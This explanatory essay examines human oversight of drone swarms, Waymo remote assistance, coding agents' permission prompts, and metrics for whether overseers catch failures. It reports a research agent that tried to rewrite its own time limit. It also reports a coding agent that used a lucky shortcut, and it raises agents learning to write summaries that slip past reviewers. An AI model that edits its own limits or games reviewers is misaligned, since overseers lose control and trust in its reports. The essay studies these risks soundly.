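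The setting was a mock town where printed tags on walls and boxes stood for clues, civilians, hostile people and explosives. Some tags could disable a vehicle that came too close. The commander had to use information gathered from the buildings to locate a high-value target, then secure it. They wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town, and could not see the real vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical ground and air vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Shifts lasted one to three and a half hours.

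The commander could manage so many vehicles because the job rarely required dealing with them one at a time. The commander asked for a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The team had written the mission plans beforehand, and aircraft flew back by themselves when they finished a task or a tag disabled them. In the formula's terms, neglect times were long and one interaction could serve a whole group.

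The commander also had help from other team members, who acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and managed the hardware, and from a researcher who relayed radio messages. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. They shared the job during the shift with the most vehicles, 140 physical and 60 simulated. The result is closer to a best case than to what a newly trained overseer could do.

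Adams and colleagues measured workload with a microphone, a noise meter, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Neural networks used the readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking load. The researchers could not use an eye tracker with the headset, so they took visual load from an existing model of a different task. They combined the five estimates into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload.

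The score crossed that threshold frequently, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates fell in overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Since the score combines several kinds of load, a burst of radio talk during a difficult decision could push it past 60 even if neither would have alone. Demanding moments in the exercise probably contributed too. DARPA's scenario quickly disabled large numbers of vehicles, and some shifts had communication failures. On a day for visitors, the team tried to launch every working vehicle at once and keep up a high tempo for 30 minutes.

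The 3.2% figure is rough. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn around the average. More seriously, they used an average value for visual load throughout, so the score could not rise when the commander suddenly had more to look at, which is the change most likely to matter in a job that consists largely of watching a display.

Completing the mission also doesn't show that the commander caught failures. Adams and colleagues measured workload, but they did not place known faults in the swarm and count how many the commander noticed. A large swarm can succeed despite failures because other vehicles can do the work of those that drop out. In the invented harbour search, five drones might find the missing person while the sixth flies over a car park, and the authority would record a success. This redundancy is valuable in a search,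 but if a faulty vehicle can hurt someone, as a drone can by falling on them, the authority needs to know whether the overseer would have noticed the fault.

### When the number of systems changes

Both the formula and most laboratory studies assume a fixed number of systems, but in practice vehicles break down, run out of power or join late. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person supervising.

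The 34 participants were recruited online, 16 for one study and 18 for another. They watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours, in which one drone disappeared, then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In one study the swarm had between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from clip to clip. In the other it had between 8 and 24, and the number changed by as many as 16.

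After small changes in swarm size, accuracy stayed much the same, but workload depended on whether the swarm had grown or shrunk. Compared with people whose swarm had not changed, those who had just watched a slightly larger swarm tended to find the same number of drones equally hard or harder, while those who had just watched a slightly smaller one found it equally hard or easier. With changes of eight or more drones, these differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

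Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually, and perhaps using large changes to clear the workload left over from a bigger swarm. Gradual increases are sensible, but large changes are harder to recommend. A large increase made people less accurate, and the idea that it "resets" the operator is only one explanation for why workload did not differ. The study also used seven-second clips, so it can't show how people would perform over a three-hour shift. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. Robotaxi companies already divide the work in a similar way.

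### Robotaxis: 43 vehicles per agent

Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle, usually at its request, without driving it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The figure is already dated, because by August the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

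Waymo's agents watch video from a car only after it sends a request. An agent answers, usually within seconds, and returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any other vehicle. The figure of 43 cars per agent is therefore not a fan-out, because no agent watches 43 cars at once. A few people can cover a large fleet this way, as long as the cars recognise when they need help. The agents' workload depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each answer takes.

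No outsider can calculate that workload, because the companies keep the request rates secret. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency varies. In its reply, which Markey's office released with Aurora's, Waymo treats the rate as a trade secret and argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of the driving software, because cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. That is a fair point about the software, but for staffing it is a reason to publish how many requests do need an answer and how long cars wait for one.

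Markey's office obtained figures for how long data typically takes to travel from the car to the remote agent. They ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. In its report, the office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice.

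These delays are short compared with the time an agent needs to look at a scene and answer. Moving an agent from Arizona to the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second to the signal's round trip, while one other car in the queue can add half a minute. Delay matters more if the scene changes while the agent is looking at it, and less if the car is stationary or moving very slowly, which Motional says is typical of its requests.

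Waymo was the only one of the companies with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and retrains them every six months. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for a US one. It asked about one agent's licence after the agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Any licence shows only that someone can drive, which is not quite the same skill as judging an unfamiliar junction from a few camera images.

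### Why average load misleads

Without real request rates, the best anyone can do is assume some. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The share of one agent's time that 43 vehicles use is:

*load = 43 × requests per vehicle per hour × 30 / 3,600*

If each of the 43 vehicles sends one request per hour, the agent works for about 21 minutes of the hour, a load of 36%, and appears to have time to spare. If each vehicle sends a request every five minutes, the fleet needs more than four agents.

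Waits become a problem well before the load reaches 100%. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely around the 30-second average, queueing theory gives an average wait of 30 × load / (1 − load) seconds for an agent working alone.

| Each vehicle sends a request (assumed) | Requests per hour | Share of one agent's time | Average wait for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 43 | 36% | 17 seconds |
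| Every 30 minutes | 86 | 72% | 76 seconds |
| Every 25 minutes | 103 | 86% | About 3 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 516 | 430% | Keeps growing |

When requests come every 25 minutes instead of every 30, the work grows by only a fifth, but the wait more than doubles. A shared pool keeps waits much shorter at ordinary loads. With 70 agents serving one queue, anyone who is free can answer a car that requests help at a busy moment in Phoenix, and busy spells in one city tend to coincide with quiet ones in another.

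Pooling works only if the requests have separate causes. If something makes many cars request help at once, the average stops being useful. If all 43 cars requested help at the same moment, one agent would take 21 minutes to reach the last of them, even if the load for the whole day was 36%.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask an agent for confirmation before they cross, a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

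A month later, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state utilities commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

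The figure of more than 1,500 is a count of stops, though some accounts give it as the number of stalled robotaxis. Waymo said some cars stopped more than once, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion as well as by dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The stalled cars still had serious consequences. A Waymo representative told the commission in January that they had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least three cars that hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

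Waymo's phone line for emergency services also backed up. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law with a deadline of 1 July 2026 requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo's account supports the lesson about averages. Staffing that had coped with scattered requests all afternoon failed within an hour, once many cars needed the same kind of help for the same reason. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match, but that was not enough on 20 December.

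The published numbers do not fit the 30-second assumption, however. At that speed, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Even if the cars had sent a request at all 7,000 crossings, the agents could have answered them in about 50 minutes. Perhaps the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the agents were on duty or certified for this kind of request. The requests may also have come in a very short burst, or the traffic jam may have produced many more requests of other kinds. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Waymo has not published the figures needed to decide between them.

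Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone may have had to free certain cars before the rest could move, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). An agent who sees one car at a time, and returns to the pool after each answer, would struggle to work out that order. Stopping to wait when unsure is a reasonable fallback for one car, but dozens of cars doing so at neighbouring junctions can keep ambulances out of a district. The harbour authority would face the same problem if all six drones landed on one pier.

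### Planning for simultaneous requests

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and request confirmation less often. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Both measures should help in the next blackout, and they are probably more effective than hiring enough agents for an event that happens once in several years. They do little about a flood, a mass evacuation or another shared cause that nobody has anticipated. The alert would be more useful if it responded to any sudden rise in waiting times.

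Zoox has a more general safeguard. Its letter to Markey says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet works whatever the cause of the surge, provided that the company acts while the cars can still reach somewhere safe to park. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests rose. It told the city that it had wanted to let passengers finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. A limit set in advance, such as pausing new trips once the average wait passes one minute, would have spared staff from weighing these factors during the emergency.

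The invented harbour search takes 170% of one person's time, so it needs at least two overseers, but three would be better because two would have almost no time left for surprises. Two of the three supervise three drones each, which fills 75% of their time, and the third supervises the vessels and the planner. Any of them can order all the drones to hover at staggered heights with one command. If a drone overseer has to leave and nobody is free to replace them, their three drones land, because the other drone overseer would otherwise have six, which is too many for one person.

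## Giving overseers what they need to notice a failure and act

With enough staff, an overseer will be free when a failure begins, but they may still miss it or be unable to stop it. In the invented harbour search, each drone overseer has a quarter of their time to spare. That spare time won't help if the overseer has become less attentive after two quiet hours, or if the hover command never reaches the drones.

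Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet:

- *Causal power.* The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access.* They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control.* They can decide on an action and follow through, which includes keeping their attention on the task.
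- *Fitting intentions.* They want to reduce the risk.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An organisation that gives an overseer a stop button that doesn't work therefore makes them less able to help and weakens the case for blaming them. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. But having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another, since a motivated expert without working controls still can't intervene.

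### Power to change the outcome

An overseer can have many controls and still lack the power to affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button or an objection that the workplace ignores by default. Time pressure can also make a control useless, as when the system accepts an override for only a split second.

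In normal operation, a broken button looks the same as a working one, so people may discover the fault only in an emergency. The harbour authority could test for this by ordering every drone to hover before each search and timing the response. Where the overseer reviews documents or decisions, the evidence is in the records. Reviewers have no power if the organisation keeps acting on outputs they reject.

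How much power an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone who checks an AI tool's university admissions recommendations may only need to be able to disregard them, while a factory worker beside a robot needs a way to stop it. Waymo's remote agents have narrow powers because they only advise the cars. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but the company told Senator Markey that they had never done so outside training. Agents therefore influence a car mainly through their advice, and they may be unable to take back wrong advice once the car is moving.

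A software agent may be able to remove a control placed on it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test by the company Sakana AI of a program meant to automate scientific research. When experiments exceeded the time limit the experimenters had set, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit that an agent can rewrite is also a pseudo-option. The experimenters could have enforced the limit from a separate account that the program had no permission to change.

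Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its passwords or demand that it repeat its work. In the agent systems they observed, builders had focused more on ways to intervene than on helping people understand what the agent was doing. They attribute this partly to confirmation prompts being easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

### Access to the relevant information

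An overseer needs to know what state the system is in, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, though that knowledge might be social or cultural as well as technical.

An overseer can miss a failure because the system doesn't display the relevant fact, because it displays the fact among thousands of others, or because a wrong result looks right. It is often hard to tell that an overseer lacks information, since they may still answer quickly and confidently. When somebody asks for their reasons, they can only repeat what the system told them.

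### The Austin school bus, 12 January 2026

A remote Waymo agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the incident in March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. On a clear, dry morning, the bus had stopped at about 7:55 am to pick up students on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop.

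1. The Waymo car, which had nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
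5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

There was no crash. The NTSB has established this sequence, partly from video, and it shows that the agent's answer was wrong. The NTSB labelled its account preliminary and was still investigating the probable cause when it published. The account doesn't cover what images the agent saw, how long they looked, how busy they were, or how much weight the car's software gave to the answer. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore goes too far. A person's error is part of the sequence, but investigators have yet to explain it or determine how much else contributed. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests that the final report could take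 12 to 24 months.

Some explanations for the mistake already look weak. The agent did not have to act quickly to prevent harm, because the car was stationary and could have waited for the bus to leave. Lax selection is not an obvious cause either, since Waymo says it reviews agents' driving histories and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. The foreign licences that concerned Markey's office don't explain the mistake, because the agent was in the United States.

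The question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An agent could answer "no" because they doubt either one, and the car cannot tell which. If the passing traffic was visible in the video, it may also have misled the agent, because four drivers had already behaved as though they were free to go. Both points are speculation until the NTSB reports what was on the screen.

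Whatever the cause turns out to be, an agent who wrongly answers "yes" only makes the car wait a little longer, while one who wrongly answers "no" may let it drive towards a child crossing the road. Waymo could ask about the bus and its signals separately, and keep the car stationary unless two agents independently agree that the signals are off. That would take more staff time, but only for questions where a wrong answer is this dangerous.

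The Austin incident also came after Waymo had updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo attributed a series of earlier incidents to a software fault. Cars stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way. The fault appeared with a release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025. The company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

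On 12 January, then, the car stopped correctly and resumed after a person gave it a wrong answer. Oversight can introduce failures, which is why Gaube and colleagues' idea of synergy requires a person to leave a system alone when it is right. But the software may also have had faults. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator began reviewing the repair in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. The review covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of the later incidents.

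A limit set beforehand would have made the agent's decision unnecessary. Koopman writes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. The district knew about the danger but had no power to keep the cars off the road. The agent, whose answer could influence what the car did, apparently misjudged the scene.

### Right answers by the wrong method

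The Austin agent had one scene to judge, but someone overseeing a software agent may have to judge hundreds of steps, and the final result can look correct even when the steps are wrong.

Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, performed ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, the agent was supposed to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the range the team had set for a correct answer.

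The team reviewed the agent's method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the true average, but the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with a different fly. Someone who checked only the final number would have approved a method that had worked by luck.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Even someone who read it all might not learn why an agent chose a particular tool or changed its approach.

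Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to work out when a walking fly's foot was on the ground. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something went wrong before the agent started labelling steps.

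Some errors don't show up in the plot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate and the code runs without errors, so a person has to know that the mistake is possible and test for it directly, perhaps by comparing a few labels with the original video.

People can also reduce the number of hidden choices by giving the agent more detailed instructions. The laboratory team argued about how much detail to include. Brief instructions left the agent to fill in more of the method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. Detailed instructions gave it intermediate steps and helper code, but a supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In ordinary use, giving the agent a solution is fine if it works, but someone who has to specify every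 step may save little effort by delegating the task.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations from the system seem to be one way to give overseers information they lack. Sterz and colleagues expect understandable systems, what-if analyses and log files to improve an overseer's knowledge, but acknowledge that related aids, such as confidence scores, have had inconsistent benefits.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more sceptical, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that explanations can increase misplaced trust, because people rarely examine each detail and an explanation can itself be wrong. An explanation can also act as an anchor, a first impression that pulls later judgement towards it. In the studies they review, people took fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do,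 and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

An agent's account of its own reasoning is particularly weak evidence. Passi and Singh point out that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in hard-to-detect ways. If the fruit fly agent had written that it "averaged speeds across the group", the sentence would have sounded right and hidden the shortcut.

The research that both works draw on suggests giving overseers something they can check for themselves. Ryo's plot is useful because a walking fly's legs alternate regardless of what the agent writes about them. In the harbour search, the camera software could show the original image beside the words "probable swimmer", so the overseer can look for the buoy's mooring line. A paragraph explaining why the software is confident would take longer to read and be harder to test. The research doesn't justify abandoning explanations,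 though, and neither work ran an experiment on them.

Sterz and colleagues describe another approach, in which the system offers a set of possible answers instead of a single recommendation. Designers choose how likely the set must be to contain the right answer. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from such a set made more accurate decisions. They can see from the size of the set how uncertain the system is, without being steered toward one answer. But because the guarantee is a probability, the only answer in a set will sometimes be wrong, and no person will see it.

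### Keeping attention and judgement

Information is useful only if the overseer keeps looking at it. Sterz and colleagues include attention under self-control, and give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Even a conscientious overseer will fail if they are exhausted or if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

Overseers find it harder to notice failures when a system is reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook other evidence of a problem the machine didn't report. When a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable to shift attention to other work. But if nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can grow into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

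Repeated approval requests can also make an overseer less attentive. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be the right response if 97% of the commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to understand, arrives less often or matters more to them. They may also reject plans for reasons of taste unrelated to safety.

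Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers blocked it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%).

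Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with loss of attention. But fatigue can't account for most of the failures, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. Shorter shifts would have helped, but most of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Automation bias probably explains some of the rest, since the testers approved the command even though the evidence against it was in its text. But some of them may not have understood the command, or may have cared less because they were in a test environment. To isolate automation bias, Anthropic would have needed a second group who saw the same commands without an agent proposing them. If that group rejected far more, the difference would be due to trust in the agent.

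Anthropic also gave the commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 89%. The company reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining combinations follow by subtraction:

| Result for 1,053 dangerous commands | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked each command, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. So a tired approver behind a good automatic check adds very little, even though an organisation could describe this as two layers of protection.

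Anthropic was arguing for its own product change, which was to replace most approval requests with the classifier. It didn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

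### What helps people stay alert

Mitchell and colleagues recommend countering the decline in attention during a session with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. They also suggest grouping related actions into one review and using automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. An overseer who sees five consequential requests a day has a better chance of examining each one than one who sees two hundred routine requests.

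The overseer can counter automation bias by recording their own judgement before seeing the system's. In the harbour search, they would mark anything that looks like a swimmer on the raw image before the camera software reveals its labels. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly counters anchoring, though people accept such systems less readily. The overseer would have time for this extra step when checking a search image, but not when two drones are eight seconds from a collision.

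Some experienced users of coding agents have already moved from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of real use, reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Overseeing the agent this way may be better than approving everything by reflex, provided that users notice problems before an irreversible step.

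### Losing the skill to oversee

A break can restore someone's attention but not a skill they have stopped practising. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as one of the "ironies of automation". Like the operator on Frizell and Weir's warship, people get out of practice and lose track of the current situation, which leaves them least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that the system can't handle.

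Lost skill affects the second condition most directly, because people need to understand a task to recognise when it has gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than people can review, so users take shortcuts. These users gather less evidence themselves, practise critical thinking less and become worse at spotting the next mistake. Beginners may never learn the task.

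They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training could reward agents for writing such summaries and make future oversight harder. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

The argument is plausible, but some parts are better supported than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking heavy AI use to weaker skills, as well as reports from developers who struggle to stay engaged. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, a quite different task from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk, not something anyone has observed from start to finish. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention within a session, but it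 can't show whether people lose skill over months.

Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents are changing so quickly. To test whether people adapt, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for a year or more and compare them with people who regularly do the work unaided.

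Loss of skill becomes apparent when the automation is off. An overseer may take much longer to do the task than before, or be unable to explain what a good result would look like. The usual remedy is practice. The harbour contractor could have its overseers fly a drone by hand and search images without the camera software every month. This takes staff time and seems wasteful while the software works well, so managers need to protect the sessions from budget cuts.

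Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that frequent approval requests work badly, and they also favour automatic checks, though the two differ in emphasis. Anthropic removes most requests and returns control to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. It also recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Both rules use people where judgement matters most, but the person called on may have spent the last few hours doing something else. The classifier is the better guard against routine dangerous commands. In the unusual cases left to the user, the agent has to give them enough context to catch up, and the user has to know the work.

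### Wanting to prevent harm

An overseer with working controls, good information and full attention may still not want to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses an AI system to choose job candidates and also has to watch it for unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who appear less suitable, the manager's two duties conflict.

Users of software agents often have the same conflict, because they want their own work finished. Anthropic reports that business users in automatic mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Those users may differ in other ways, but if frequent approvals slow people down, anyone whose manager counts code changes has a reason to approve quickly.

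In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. A developer might reasonably do this on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, but it is a warning sign on systems that matter, especially near a deadline.

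Being answerable for a decision may make some overseers more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overriding a system if each override requires a report and they doubt they can justify it. An organisation could ask for equally brief reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that letting the system continue doesn't always take less work. Overseers with dull jobs also sometimes override good outputs to feel needed.

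Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the system's output goes through. They would also give credit for careful scrutiny and remove targets that reward volume. An independent reviewer may, however, know less about the task than the person who requested it. In the harbour search, the drone overseers could stay on the search team if nobody judges them by the area they cover and they can halt a drone without asking the search coordinator.

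Overseers also need to be motivated to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues point to research that links motivation to varied work, a visible purpose, some autonomy and feedback. Feedback may be the easiest of these to neglect in remote assistance. An agent who returns to a shared pool after each answer might never learn that their answer led a car to drive past a school bus, unless somebody tells them.

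### Signs that an overseer is only a formality

An organisation can look for most of these problems before an accident happens. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the system, though they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an overseer who knows that a manager times the reviews can leave each request open for a minute without reading it. Any single sign below may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove neglect.

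- Nobody has recently tested the stop control under working conditions or timed how long it takes to have an effect.
- The organisation goes ahead with outputs that the overseer has rejected.
- The system can change its own limits or permissions.
- The overseer sees the system's conclusion but can't inspect the image, data or command behind it.
- When someone asks why they approved an action, the overseer can only repeat the system's explanation.
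- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated requests take no longer than simple ones.
- The overseer stops asking for more information, even when a mistake would be serious.
- People approve more requests late in a shift, and the requests themselves haven't changed.
- The overseer has never done the task without the system, or hasn't for months.
- Their pay or targets depend on the output they are supposed to question.
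- Stopping the system requires a written justification, but letting it continue doesn't.
- Nobody can remember a case in which the overseer changed what happened.

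## Testing whether the oversight catches failures

An organisation can use warning signs to decide where to look, but it can only find out whether an overseer catches failures by counting how often the overseer does. This requires collecting cases in which the system was wrong and cases in which it was right, and recording what the overseer did in each.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as the framework for this counting. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from a noisy background. In oversight, the signal is an error by the system, and each case has one of four outcomes:

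| | The overseer intervenes | The overseer lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| The system is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The system is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of failures that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions that they flag. Neither is informative alone. For example, without a false alarm rate for Anthropic's coding testers, it is unclear whether they couldn't recognise dangerous commands or were just reluctant to refuse.

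Langer and colleagues separate these two possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. *Response bias* is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive, in effect their threshold for intervening. An overseer who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms. Improving one rate without worsening the other requires greater sensitivity.

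The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Telling overseers to be more careful may only lower their threshold, while showing them the original image beside the software's label could increase their sensitivity.

The usual measure of sensitivity is:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula assumes that the evidence an overseer perceives follows one bell curve when the system is right and another, equally wide, when it is wrong. The distance between the two peaks is *d′*. An overseer who guesses scores zero, and one with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate scores about 2.2.

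All of this requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is easy when a drone heads for a mast. Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because a hit under one standard may be a false alarm under another.

### Ten thousand assignments

In the invented harbour search, suppose the planner issues 10,000 assignments over a year and 50 of them are wrong. With a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the overseer catches 35 of the wrong assignments and misses 15, but also stops about 498 of the 9,950 correct ones. Fewer than 7% of the overseer's interventions are justified, even though both rates sound respectable.

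The false alarms accumulate because correct assignments are 199 times as common as wrong ones. The overseer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.35% for even half of the interventions to be justified.

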